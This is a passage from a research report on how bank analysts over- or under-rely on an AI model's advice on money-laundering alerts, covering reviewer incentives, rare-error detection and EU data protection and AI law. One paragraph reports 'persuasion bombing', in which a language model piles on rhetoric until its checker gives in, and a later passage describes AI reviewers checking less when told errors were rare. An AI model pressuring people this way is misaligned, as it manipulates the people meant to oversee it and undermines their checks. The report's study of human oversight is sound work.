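Ayoubi gave no comparable figure for correct advice. *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, the consultancy Okoone's blog post about the revised paper, reports that the reasons also led evaluators to pass fewer proposals that experts would have rejected. So the reasons seem to have made evaluators follow both right and wrong rejections more often, with no overall gain.

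An assistant's reasons can lead people to follow wrong advice even when its advice is mostly right. In a choice between two options, the reasons change the decision only if they persuade someone who would otherwise have overruled the advice. They reduce errors only if the advice is right in more than half of those cases. For example, an assistant might be right about 95% of all alerts but only half of the ones analysts would dispute. Persuading analysts to accept its advice on the disputed alerts would make the bank's records look more consistent but would not reduce errors.

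### Laypeople who read persuasive reasons

Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) looked at correct and incorrect advice separately in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. They recruited 320 people online and asked them to predict either whether a person earned above a certain income or whether a student would pass a course. Participants saw a table of facts about the person and a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right about 67 to 76% of the time. Some got the prediction without reasons, while others also read reasons in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

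The reasons made people follow the prediction more often, whether it was correct or wrong, but didn't significantly change their accuracy. Before the experiment, Marusich and colleagues expected more persuasive reasons to make people less accurate, but their main analysis didn't support this. In a later, exploratory analysis, people who read the more persuasive reasons seemed to take longer and to be worse at telling correct predictions from wrong ones.

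The participants also learned after each decision whether they had been right, which should have helped them notice when the predictions were unreliable. Bank analysts rarely get such feedback.

Both experiments provide fairly good evidence that written reasons increase agreement with advice, although the average effect is small. Neither provides good evidence that reasons make decisions worse overall. In a newer medical study, family doctors and laypeople judged images of skin lesions with various kinds of AI help. Digital Health Insights (2026) reports that adding an explanation to a prediction may have done more harm than good in some situations.

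An assistant that answers questions may be more persuasive than fixed text. MIT Sloan quotes the researcher Steven Randazzo on "persuasion bombing", in which a language model produces increasingly forceful rhetoric in support of its answer until the person checking its work gives in. The article recommends checking facts outside the chat. For the café, that would mean opening the account records instead of asking the assistant to confirm its answer.

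### When readers see only the summary

In all of these experiments, people could compare the advice with the facts of the case. Alessa and colleagues, who measured slant in summaries of news and product reviews, also tested what happens when readers can't make that comparison. They asked 70 people whether they would buy products such as headsets, headlamps and radios after reading either an original review or a language model's summary of it.

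People said they would buy the product in 84% of cases after reading a summary, compared with 52% after reading the original reviews. The difference is 32 percentage points, which means they were about 62% more likely to say they would buy after reading a summary, not "32% more likely" as UC San Diego describes it.

The researchers chose summaries that had drastically changed the framing, for example from negative to positive, so the result shows how much a badly slanted summary can matter, not the effect of an average one. Participants also didn't have to pay for a headlamp, so they had little reason to be careful.

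These readers weren't necessarily showing automation bias, because they couldn't have known that the original review was less favourable. An analyst who reads that the café's takings are "consistent with a busy summer season" and doesn't open the records is in much the same position. The analyst can open them, but a well-written summary gives little reason to. Training analysts to be more sceptical would help only if it led them to check the records more often.

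### Experts doing their own work

Automation bias may be weaker in professionals than many experiments suggest. In a survey of studies of AI systems that explain their output, Ziadeh and Knoche counted nine that found automation bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks from their own field.

Many of the studies that did find automation bias used people with little reason to care about the answer. In five, participants recruited through Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs did things like predict whether a criminal would reoffend. Two used experts but gave them unfamiliar work, such as having medical students label articles by topic. Three tested experts on realistic tasks and found much weaker evidence of bias. (These groups add up to ten, not nine, so the count is unreliable, but the pattern doesn't depend on one study.)

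This is encouraging for banks, since their analysts are trained for the work and do it for a living. In the pathology experiment, more experienced experts also relied less on the AI. But the experts at MIT Solve were also doing something close to their normal work, and the written reasons influenced them about as much as they did the students.

The type of task may explain part of the pattern. Most studies that found automation bias asked people to predict the future from incomplete data, which is hard. Ziadeh and Knoche distinguish this from diagnosis, where people have nearly all the relevant facts, and from inference, where they must explain a past event without some of the important facts. Alert review is mostly inference, because the analyst can see that the café deposited $40,000 but not who spent the money there. Expertise may therefore protect an analyst less than it protects a doctor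 who can see the whole lesion.

The survey also suggests that people rely on AI most when the facts of a case support different conclusions. A bank that tests its analysts only on customers who are clearly laundering money or clearly innocent would probably underestimate how much the assistant influences them.

### Ignoring good advice

People also reject advice they should have followed, which researchers call under-reliance. An interview published by MIT IDE, a research group on the digital economy, describes an experiment in which fact-checkers saw an AI system's estimate of the probability that a statement was true. When the AI was very confident, the fact-checkers did worse than the AI alone. They sometimes overrode it even when it gave a statement a 95% chance of being true.

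In a bank, the assistant might correctly recommend escalating an alert because the café's cash goes abroad two days after each deposit. An analyst who has closed dozens of café alerts that summer might assume the transfers are payments to a supplier and close this one too. The analyst would then have wrongly closed the alert, just like one who trusted an assistant that missed the transfers.

Telling analysts to be suspicious of the assistant could lead them to miss more crime. At MIT Solve, evaluators who saw only the recommendation followed it far more often than chance agreement would explain, and they chose better proposals than evaluators who had no recommendation, who had apparently been too lenient. Analysts need to be able to tell good advice from bad, and how often they overrule the assistant doesn't show whether they can.

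A bank could find out more by reinvestigating a sample of the alerts its analysts closed, including both alerts the assistant recommended escalating and alerts it recommended closing. If the bank leaves out the second group, it will find only the mistakes analysts made when they disagreed with the assistant.

### From innovation screening to alert review

MIT Solve's screening resembles first-level alert review. In both, a small staff reviews many similar cases, spends little time on each and filters out many before anyone looks more closely. Most decisions also depend partly on judgement, and the reviewer may never learn whether a rejected case was worth pursuing.

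Rejecting a proposal in the MIT Solve experiment is harder to compare with an analyst's decision. For an evaluator, rejection was both easy and cautious, because it ended the work and avoided spending money on a weak idea. For an analyst, closing an alert ends the work, but escalating it is more cautious. Okoone reports that the researchers behind the revised paper name compliance screening and fraud detection as areas where written explanations could support conservative decisions. That might be true if explanations mainly make people more cautious. If they mainly make people more willing to finish a case, they would make wrong closures more likely. The experiment can't separate these effects.

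Without recommendations, evaluators passed 68% of proposals, while GPT-4 recommended passing only 42%, partly because the researchers had set it to be strict. Its recommendations often differed from the evaluators' own judgements, so they could change many decisions. Bank analysts, by contrast, already close most alerts, and an assistant will usually recommend the same. Its reasons would then change few decisions, but those few could include a large share of the suspicious cases.

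Bank analysts also differ from the evaluators in training and incentives. The evaluators had a 12-minute training session and only modest pay or course credit at stake. Analysts have more training, quality assurance staff recheck some of their work, and some countries hold individual employees liable if they fail to report a suspicion. These differences should make analysts more careful.

But these incentives could also encourage analysts to go along with the assistant. If the assistant recommends closing the café's alert and gives three reasons, a justification is already on file for an analyst who agrees, while one who disagrees has to write their own and may have to defend it to a manager if the café turns out to be innocent. None of these experiments tested people who had to answer for their decisions in this way, so it isn't clear which effect would be stronger.

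There is good reason to expect a recommendation to influence analysts, and moderate reason to expect written reasons to add to that influence on questions of judgement. It would be a mistake to apply the podcast's 80% and 40% figures to a bank. The experiments also provide almost no estimate of how often analysts would miss facts that a summary left out.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

If recommendations act as anchors, a natural remedy is to have people form a view before they see the recommendation. Several evaluators whom Lane and colleagues interviewed suggested this. Ziadeh and Knoche cite three studies, all with experts, to support the idea that people use AI more appropriately and decide more accurately when they form a hypothesis before consulting it.

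Lane and colleagues warn that deciding before seeing an AI's recommendation could take evaluators more time and mental effort. An analyst who fully investigates the café alone and then reads the assistant's work will spend longer on the alert than an analyst with no assistant. The bank might still get better decisions, but it would lose the time saving that probably led it to buy the assistant.

A quicker method would be to ask the analyst for a provisional answer after a brief look at the alert. But that answer would be based on little evidence, and the analyst might then defend it against a correct recommendation. The method could replace some over-reliance with under-reliance.

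Another option is to show the assistant's evidence but withhold its recommendation, at least at first. This is a form of "cognitive forcing", which means designing a task so that people have to think before they accept an answer. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) compares this with a design where people choose a hypothesis and the system shows them the relevant evidence. People were significantly less likely to reject good advice when they could explore hypotheses than when they saw only an explanation without a recommendation. For the café, the analyst could ask for evidence on "seasonal trade" and then on "structuring".

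*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) reports a less encouraging experiment, in which participants saw evidence for and against each option but no recommendation. Their decisions didn't improve significantly, and they made little use of the evidence. An analyst late in a long shift might not read such evidence, and so wouldn't benefit from it.

The simplest option is to keep the recommendation and drop the reasons. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) suggests this for screening decisions, citing the MIT Solve experiment, though it also calls for more research on explanations that keep people thinking critically. This would be hard to adopt for alerts because an analyst would have to search the records to find out why the assistant recommended closing the café's alert, and the bank would have no explanation on file unless the analyst wrote one. A bank could instead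 show the facts, including any that count against closing the alert, with links to the records, and leave out the paragraph that argues for a decision.

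## How much does a human reviewer add when the assistant is usually right?

When the assistant is almost never wrong, analysts who follow it too readily do little harm, but they add little value, because the bank pays them to find the few alerts the assistant gets wrong.

### Ten thousand alerts

Suppose a bank has 10,000 alerts, of which 500 should lead to a SAR. The assistant recommends closing 8,125 of them, and 50 of those closures would be wrong (0.62%). It recommends escalating the other 1,875, which include the remaining 450 suspicious alerts and 1,425 false ones.

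Analysts spend five minutes checking each recommended closure, or about 677 hours in total. If they catch 60% of the wrong closures, they miss 20 and spend about 23 hours for each one they catch. If they catch 10%, they miss 45 and spend about 135 hours for each one they catch.

Analysts working without the assistant might miss 20% of the 500 suspicious alerts, or 100. The assisted team misses 45 if its reviewers catch only 10% of the wrong closures. But nearly all of that improvement comes from the assistant, because the team would have missed only 50 if nobody had reviewed the closures. The reviewers spent 677 hours catching five cases. A bank that saw misses fall from 100 to 45 could easily conclude that its human review was working well.

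These totals assume that analysts never close an alert the assistant was right to escalate, but in practice they sometimes will. According to *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people rely more on automation as it becomes more reliable, but still less than its reliability warrants.

The table adds this error. Each figure is the number of suspicious alerts the team misses, compared with 100 for analysts working alone.

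| Share of the assistant's wrong closures that analysts catch | No correct escalations wrongly closed | 10% wrongly closed | 20% wrongly closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (nobody reviews closures) | 50 | 95 | 140 |
| 10% | 45 | 90 | 135 |
| 60% | 20 | 65 | 110 |

If analysts wrongly close 10% of the correct escalations, they lose 45 cases, more than the 30 that good reviewers recover from the closures. At 20%, the team misses more cases than unaided analysts do in every row. The assistant could already have wrongly closed any suspicious alert it escalated, and the analyst's review adds a second chance of that error.

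Analysts should do better than 20% when an alert arrives with a warning. But they can't pass on everything the assistant escalates, because about three-quarters of those alerts are false.

The 60% and 10% figures are invented, but researchers have measured catch rates in other kinds of work. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. They caught omissions about as often as false statements, even though an omission leaves nothing on the screen to check.

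In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. At those rates, the bank's reviewers would catch 22 wrong closures and query about 808 correct ones. Fewer than 3% of their queries would uncover a case worth reporting, so they might soon stop raising them. They may well catch a smaller share of the errors than the experts did, because only 1 in 162 of the bank's closures is wrong, whereas about a quarter of the ratings in the experiment were planted errors.

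### Why rare errors are hard to notice

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) reported in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* that people searching images for a target become much less accurate when it seldom appears. In later experiments, miss rates rose from about 10% to 30 or 40% when researchers made the target rarer and changed nothing else.

The best evidence from people doing their real job comes from breast cancer screening. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) reports a study of 14 radiologists at a hospital who agreed to take part. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 100 old cases, 50 of them with cancer, into the radiologists' normal work. This raised the share of scans with cancer from about 0.3% to 1%; the 0.62% in the example falls between the two. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases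 in one session, where half of the scans showed cancer.

The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in normal work but only 12% of the same cancers in the session. All six readers found the same seven of the 15 cancers that the clinic had missed, and at least one reader found each of the other eight, so these cancers were visible to a radiologist who expected to see cancers.

The two settings differed in more than the number of cancers. The session was an experiment, with no real patients depending on the result, and each planted case in the clinic had only one reader. But readers missed more in the clinic, even though they would probably try harder with real patients.

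Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets became rare, people's ability to tell them from everything else hardly changed, but the amount of evidence they wanted before reporting one rose a great deal, by about 1.8 standard deviations. Professionals were no less affected than novices. Small studies found the largest shifts, so the true average is probably lower.

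If the same happens with alerts, more training in the signs of laundering may not help much. An analyst could notice that the café's card takings stayed flat, and know what that can mean, but still close the alert because the last 160 recommendations to close were right.

The effect may be smaller for analysts because they rarely learn whether their decisions were right. Caruso and colleagues found a bigger shift when people got this feedback after every decision, and in several experiments the shift disappeared without it. However, radiologists in ordinary screening don't immediately learn whether they read each scan correctly either, and they still missed more in the clinic.

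The other reason is that these are searches of images, whereas an alert summary is text and the evidence may not be on the screen. *You shall not pass*, an experiment on spotting fake IDs, is a little closer to compliance work, though it also uses pictures. In that experiment, people made more errors on whichever kind of case was rarer, even when that kind made up 20% of the total.

A recommendation can make a rare error even harder to find. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, notes that computer cues help people find rare cancers when the cues are right, but make people worse at it when the cues are wrong. In her experiment, people missed fewer cancers, without raising more false alarms, when they searched the image before seeing the cues.

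### When the errors share a cause

The example has so far treated the assistant's 50 wrong closures as unrelated. Suppose instead that 50 of the 500 suspicious alerts concern businesses that mix criminal cash with their takings, like the guilty version of the café. The assistant mistakes the activity in 40 of these alerts for seasonal trade and recommends closing them. It wrongly recommends closing only 10 of the other 450 suspicious alerts.

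If 400 of the recommended closures concern cash businesses and 10% of those are wrong, compared with 0.13% of the other 7,725, the overall error rate is still 0.62%.

Unaided analysts who miss 20% of every kind of case would miss 10 of the 50 cash businesses. The assisted team misses 16 if its reviewers catch 60% of the wrong closures, and 36 if they catch 10%. So the bank misses far fewer cases overall but is worse at detecting one laundering method, and a criminal who gets through once has good reason to use that method again.

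Something similar has happened in cancer screening. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence*, a review of AI in mammography, includes a study of 9,581 scans in which an AI system rated about 5,080 as low-risk. Only seven of those (0.14%) showed cancer, but six of the seven were spiky masses in women with dense breasts. Nobody could have seen this similarity from the 0.14% figure alone. Some of it may be coincidence, because seven cases are very few and spiky masses are common in breast cancer.

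A bank can look for such clusters by sorting its errors by laundering method. HKMA's *Insights for Design, Implementation and Optimisation of Transaction Monitoring Systems* (2024), guidance from Hong Kong's banking regulator, describes a bank that considers existing and emerging laundering methods, and the risks in each line of business, when it reviews its monitoring system each year. That review covers the system's coverage rather than an assistant's errors, but a bank could sort its wrong closures by the same laundering methods.

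Reviewers may also notice a cluster themselves, depending on how the bank distributes alerts. An analyst who handles every cash business will find that one closure in ten looks wrong. If 20 analysts share all 8,125 closures at random, each will see about two of these closures among some 400, which is unlikely to look like a pattern.

Reviewers are even less likely to notice isolated errors. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* used millions of trials from a phone game in which players search luggage for banned items. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The ten wrong closures outside cash businesses are as rare as the items in the second group. Players have less at stake than analysts, so the 27%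 figure does not predict how many such errors a bank's analysts would catch.

### Why attention costs more as reliability rises

Even analysts who could find the errors may have little reason to look. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton business school call this the human-AI contracting paradox. As the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative explains, a reviewer has to make an effort on every case, but when the AI is reliable, that effort almost never changes the result. An employer therefore has to pay more and more to keep the reviewer attentive. The employer may even do better with a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

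Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a more general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. In their model, the AI makes an error with probability *p*, and the reviewer catches it with probability *q*, which rises with the reviewer's effort, so the final answer is wrong with probability *p*(1 − *q*). The employer can check answers but can't see how much effort the reviewer makes.

Suppose an analyst would give up as much as $3 to avoid spending five minutes checking a closure carefully, and the bank pays a bonus for every correct disposition. If the assistant's error rate is 0.62% and a careful check has a 60% chance of catching an error, checking makes a correct disposition only 0.37 percentage points more likely. The bonus would have to be about $810 for checking to be worth the effort ($3 ÷ 0.0037). If the assistant were wrong ten times as often, about $81 would be enough.

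The bank would also pay this bonus on thousands of closures that were correct anyway. It would spend about $6.6 million over all 8,125 closures to catch 30 errors.

Yin and colleagues show that under simple bonuses like this one, the required pay rises in proportion to 1/*p*. Under more elaborate schemes that depend only on whether the answers are right, the required pay still grows without limit as errors become rarer, although the proven minimum grows much more slowly.

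Their solution is to plant known errors among the real cases and pay a bonus only for catching those. The reward for checking then depends on how often the bank plants errors, no matter how reliable the assistant is. If 2% of the closures were planted errors, a bonus of $250 per catch would cover the analyst's $3, and the bank would pay about $24,000 in total.

Most analysts earn a salary, so a bank will never face the $6.6 million bill. A bank can also observe some effort, such as whether the analyst opened the card takings, although the model assumes it can't. But a salaried analyst has much the same choice, because careful checking takes time away from the rest of the queue and seldom produces anything a manager would notice.

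Some field evidence suggests that people respond this way. Collins, in *Human-AI collaboration*, describes an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which recruiters assessed résumés with AI systems of different quality. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each résumé and followed its recommendations blindly, while those with the worse AI stayed more alert and improved with practice. The study was an unpublished working paper when Collins wrote, and recruiters face different consequences from analysts.

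### Fatigue and quotas

Hardly anyone has measured whether tired analysts and heavy workloads lead to missed money-laundering cases, though writers on the subject often blame them. *Dynamic Trust Modulation and Human Oversight in AI-Driven AML Systems* (Diaz, Alsadoon and colleagues, 2025) links failures at the Australian bank Westpac to fatigue from too many alerts, but it is a literature review with a conceptual framework and does not measure how analysts' decisions change over a shift.

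Laboratory research offers only hints. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 members of the public search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable sign that time limits made people demand more evidence, but those limits were a few seconds per image. A daily quota of alerts is a different kind of pressure, so a bank would have to test its effect on its own staff.

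### Close low-risk alerts automatically, or review them all?

If reviewing the assistant's closures catches so little, a bank may question whether to pay for it at all. In the example, dropping that review would free 677 hours, enough to spend nearly 22 more minutes on each of the 1,875 escalated alerts.

Whether this is a good trade depends on what analysts achieve with the extra minutes. They would have to reduce the share of correct escalations they wrongly close by about 7 percentage points, for instance from 10% to 3%, to make up for the 30 wrong closures that good reviewers would have caught. A reduction of about 1 point would make up for the five that weak reviewers would have caught. Suspicious alerts would also make up 24% of analysts' cases instead of 5%. If the research on rare targets applies to analysts, this should make them more willing to escalate.

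*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) gives a way to calculate when checking stops being worthwhile, even for someone who cares about every error. In one of its examples, checking for an error takes five minutes on average, fixing one takes ten, and missing one takes up 600 minutes of someone's time later. Checking then saves time only if the error rate is above 5 ÷ (600 − 10), or about 0.85%. The assistant's error rate is 0.62%, so by this calculation the bank should stop reviewing the cases the assistant closes.

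However, this result depends on treating a wrong closure as equivalent to 600 minutes (10 hours) of work. If the figure is more than about 14 hours, checking is worthwhile again. A missed launderer surely does more harm than that, mostly to people outside the bank, so a bank that counts only the harm to itself will stop checking too early.

Using the average error rate for every kind of alert will also lead to wrong decisions about when to check. Among cash businesses, where 10% of closures are wrong, checking is clearly worthwhile even at 600 minutes. Lijo tested a similar mistake on AI reviewers that checked figures in AI-written briefs. When he told a reviewer that the drafts contained errors a tenth as often as they did, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs, up from none. The experiment supports the logic of his model, but human reviewers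 may change how much they check by less than the AI reviewers did.

Parts of the industry favour more automation. The Wolfsberg Group, an association of large banks, encourages banks to move from rule-based monitoring towards approaches that include machine learning and automation. BlockSec's *Is It Legal to Auto-Close Crypto Compliance Alerts?* concedes that reviewing every alert is safest if an examiner later asks questions, but argues that it is also the most expensive option and makes reviewers tired and inconsistent. BlockSec sells compliance software and gives no data for the claim about tiredness.

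*AI Machine learning in transaction monitoring*, a 2026 paper from the Dutch banks' trade association, NVB, stresses that analysts, not automated systems, currently decide whether to file a report. A bank could follow that principle and still let software close alerts.

The U.S. Bank case is the best-known warning against leaving alerts unreviewed. According to FinCEN (2018), the bank spent too little on anti-money-laundering work from 2011 to 2014, in part by capping the number of alerts its monitoring system could generate. The Department of Justice noted that the bank had only 32 investigators even when its assets exceeded $340 billion.

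The bank knew the caps were causing it to miss suspicious activity. Steptoe's *FinCEN Penalizes Compliance Officer for Anti-Money Laundering Failures* reports that staff tested transactions below the cut-off from 2007 to April 2012 and found a significant amount of it. Ncontracts, a compliance-software company, says that 30 to 80% of the tested transactions would have needed a SAR, and that the executive responsible ended the tests and kept the caps.

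That share is at least 48 times the 0.62% in the example. U.S. Bank set its limits to suit its staffing, so nothing ensured that the alerts it suppressed were low-risk. The case is strong evidence against ignoring test results and against closing alerts because there are too few people to review them. It is weaker evidence against closing alerts that a bank has good reason to think are harmless.

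By the statistical rule that Lijo uses, a bank would have to recheck about 486 closed alerts and find no errors to be 95% confident that the error rate was no higher than 0.62%. To show this separately for each of ten laundering methods, it would have to recheck about 4,860 alerts.

Once a bank knows where the errors are concentrated, it can review only those closures. In the clustered example, analysts who catch 60% of wrong closures could review just the 400 involving cash businesses and catch 24 errors in 33 hours. Reviewing the other 7,725 would take 644 hours and catch six more. A bank that closed all 8,125 alerts automatically from the start might never discover that most of the errors involved cash businesses, unless it rechecked some of the closed alerts.

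## When does the law treat a reviewed alert as an automated decision?

European and British data protection law gives people rights against decisions that software makes alone, but only when those decisions seriously affect them. Freezing the café's account would stop the owner from paying the staff, while the owner wouldn't notice if software closed the alert. Whether the law treats a reviewed alert as an automated decision therefore depends on what the bank does to the customer as well as how much a person was involved in the decision.

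Suppose from here on that the café is in Europe and that its owner is a sole trader. This matters because data protection law covers people, not companies. (The United States has no general federal law of this kind.)

### What the bank can do to the café's owner

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions that have a legal effect on a person or "similarly significantly" affect them. A legal effect changes someone's rights, for example by ending a contract. Other effects count if they are about as serious.

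| What the bank does | Effect on the owner | Legal or similarly significant effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Closes the alert | None | No |
| Asks for invoices and watches the account more closely | Extra paperwork | Usually not |
| Holds a payment | Perhaps late rent or wages | Depends on the amount and the delay |
| Freezes the account | The café can't pay anyone | Very likely |
| Closes the account | The contract ends | Yes |
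| Files a confidential report | Nothing visible, but perhaps an investigation | Arguable |

Most of these answers are inferences from the wording, but the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, has addressed the freeze. Its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), gives the example of software that freezes a bank account because of potentially fraudulent activity. The ICO says this "can be a significant decision" because it affects the person's finances.

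The report is the hardest case. Filing it doesn't change the owner's rights, and the authorities may never act on it. But under EU rules that apply from July 2027, a bank must hold any transaction it suspects until it has filed a report and followed any instructions it receives. If it hears nothing within three working days of filing, it may let the payment through after assessing the risk. A suspicion can therefore keep the owner from the money for several days, even if the report has no legal effect.

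The first row of the table matters most for the errors that earlier sections discussed. Article 22 protects customers, such as an innocent café owner, from a bank's software. It offers no protection against a wrong closure, because closing an alert on a guilty customer leaves that customer no worse off, and the article doesn't protect the public.

### The credit score that counted as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Since a December 2023 judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (case C-634/21), banks can't safely assume that an employee's approval of the outcome prevents the rule from applying.

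The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay loans. According to the CJEU (2023), a woman asked SCHUFA about her data after a lender turned her down. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the details and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it made no decisions, because its clients chose whom to lend to.

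The Court applied three conditions, all of which had to hold:

1. There must be a decision. The Court read this word broadly enough to include the calculation of a score.
2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's software calculated the score, so this condition held.
3. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led banks to refuse the loan "in almost all cases".

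The score was itself the automated decision because it played "a determining role" in the lending. The Court therefore did not have to ask how carefully anyone at the bank had reviewed the application. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* concludes that human involvement made no difference where banks followed the score almost every time.

The German court had also worried about a gap in the law. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank couldn't explain it because it lacked the information.

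### Does the same reasoning cover an assistant's recommendation?

The judgment was about credit, so applying it to alerts is an inference. The argument is that an assistant that recommends freezing the café's account has evaluated a person automatically, as SCHUFA's software did. If analysts accept nearly every such recommendation, the assistant plays a determining role in what happens to the customer.

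There are good arguments against it too. SCHUFA and the lenders were separate companies, which created the gap that worried the German court. A bank that runs its own assistant makes the decision and holds the information behind it, so the customer knows whom to ask. The analyst can also open the café's records, whereas SCHUFA's clients couldn't see how it had weighed the applicant's data. And a recommendation to escalate usually leads to a second investigation, after which someone else may decide to take no action.

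The inference therefore seems weak for a first-level escalation and much stronger for a recommendation to freeze or close an account that takes effect when one analyst clicks "accept". It is weakest for the score that raises the alert, because most alerts are closed without action and the score seldom determines what happens to anyone.

To measure its legal exposure, a bank has to count the right recommendations. Suppose an assistant handles 10,000 alerts and recommends closing 9,800 of them and freezing the customer's account in the other 200.

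| | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations to close the alert that analysts accept | 99% | 95% |
| Recommendations to freeze the account that analysts accept | 60% | 100% |
| Overall agreement | 98.2% | 95.1% |

Bank A has the higher overall agreement rate, but Bank B has more reason to worry about the SCHUFA judgment, because every recommendation against a Bank B customer takes effect. The Court set no percentage at which a score becomes a decision. "Almost all cases" was the German court's finding about German lenders, so a bank can't rule out the risk by keeping agreement below, say, 95%. The three conditions also don't include accuracy, so recommendations could count as decisions even if analysts always accept them because they are always right.

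If a recommendation counts as an automated decision, Article 22 prohibits it unless the decision is necessary for a contract with the customer, the customer has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards. Consent won't work here because a launderer would refuse it. A bank therefore depends mostly on legal authorisation, and the GDPR's preamble lists monitoring fraud and tax evasion among the purposes for which lawmakers can grant it.

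A bank can also avoid the problem by ensuring that a person really decides. According to the law firm DLA Piper, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, has consistently held that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the outcome.

### What changes for EU banks in July 2027

*Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024) is a single set of anti-money-laundering rules for banks and other firms across the EU. It entered into force in July 2024 but applies from 10 July 2027. Article 76(5) permits automated decisions and the use of AI systems on three conditions.

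The system may use only data that the bank obtained under the regulation's chapter on customer due diligence. That chapter covers transaction monitoring, so the café's deposits and the file on its owner should qualify. But the rules on suspicion reports and on information shared between banks are outside that chapter. A literal reading could therefore restrict an assistant that consults earlier suspicion reports or, like the prototype by Torres and colleagues, retrieves similar past cases.

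**The person.** Some decisions need "meaningful human intervention" to make sure they are accurate and appropriate:

- starting, refusing or continuing a business relationship with a customer;
- carrying out or refusing an occasional transaction, meaning one outside any continuing relationship, such as a money transfer for someone who walks in off the street;
- increasing or decreasing the extent of due diligence on a customer.

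**The explanation.** The customer may obtain an explanation of the decision and challenge it, "except in relation to a report" of suspicion.

The list in the second condition is both wider and narrower than Article 22. It is wider because it includes closer checks, which rarely affect anyone enough for Article 22 to apply, and even decisions to relax checks. If an assistant lowers the café's risk rating and the bank stops asking questions, the owner has no reason to complain, but the regulation still requires a person to consider the change. This is one of the few places where requiring human involvement protects against missed laundering.

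The list in Article 76(5) is narrower than Article 22 because it doesn't mention holding a payment from an existing customer's account or freezing the account. A freeze that lasts for months might amount to refusing to continue the relationship, which is on the list, but a two-day freeze probably doesn't, so Article 22 still matters for short freezes. A bank might argue that Article 76(5) provides the legal authorisation Article 22 requires, since it allows automated decisions and requires human involvement only for those on the list. The courts would have to decide whether its safeguards are enough for that purpose.

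Closing an alert isn't on the list either, so Article 76(5) doesn't require a bank to have a person review every closure. The bank must still assess transactions against all the relevant facts it holds, and supervisors may expect more. The list also leaves out the decision to file a report, but another article requires the bank's compliance officer to send the report to the authorities. The text doesn't specify how much of the case the officer must read first, so forwarding an assistant's draft could satisfy the wording, but it would hardly serve the purpose of the rule.

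Article 76(5) also differs from Article 22 in the effect of human review. Under Article 22, enough human involvement takes the decision outside the rule, and the customer loses the rights that come with it. Article 76(5) covers decisions "resulting from" automated processes or processes involving AI, without the word "solely". So the café's owner could probably ask for an explanation of a closed account even if an analyst had carefully reviewed the assistant's recommendation.

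Banks that exchange customer information in formal partnerships may share what an AI system has generated only if the process was subject to "adequate human oversight". A bank that receives another bank's information must also assess it before acting on it. Otherwise, one assistant's mistaken profile of the café could lead several banks to turn the owner away.

### Is a laundering assistant "high-risk" under the AI Act?

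The AI Act (European Union, 2024) regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. Its heaviest duties fall on "high-risk" systems, many of which appear in Annex III. Point 5(b) of that annex covers systems that assess people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores, except those used to detect financial fraud.

This exception only removes fraud detection from the entry on credit. An assistant that reviews the café's deposits isn't assessing its owner's credit, so it doesn't need the exception. Nothing else in Annex III mentions banks' money-laundering checks. The entry on law enforcement covers systems for use by the authorities or on their behalf, while a bank reviewing alerts is carrying out its own legal duty. The better view is therefore that an ordinary anti-laundering assistant isn't high-risk, and that it hardly matters whether laundering counts as "financial fraud".

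A bank would have trouble relying on the fraud exception if it used the same system for lending, because a risk profile that also helped decide whether the café's owner got a loan would come close to a credit assessment. The bank would have a second problem from July 2027, when the anti-money-laundering regulation will prohibit using personal data processed under it for commercial purposes.

Article 14 of the AI Act, on human oversight, applies only to high-risk systems. It requires a design that lets people understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias. A bank could sensibly apply these requirements to an anti-money-laundering assistant, but Article 14 usually doesn't oblige it to. The Act's separate right to an explanation of individual decisions also applies only where a high-risk system is involved.

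Article 5(1)(d) of the Act may deserve more attention from banks than the high-risk list does. It bans systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. It doesn't ban systems that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to criminal activity. An alert about actual deposits should therefore fall outside the ban. A system that flagged people mainly for their age or nationality would be much harder to defend.

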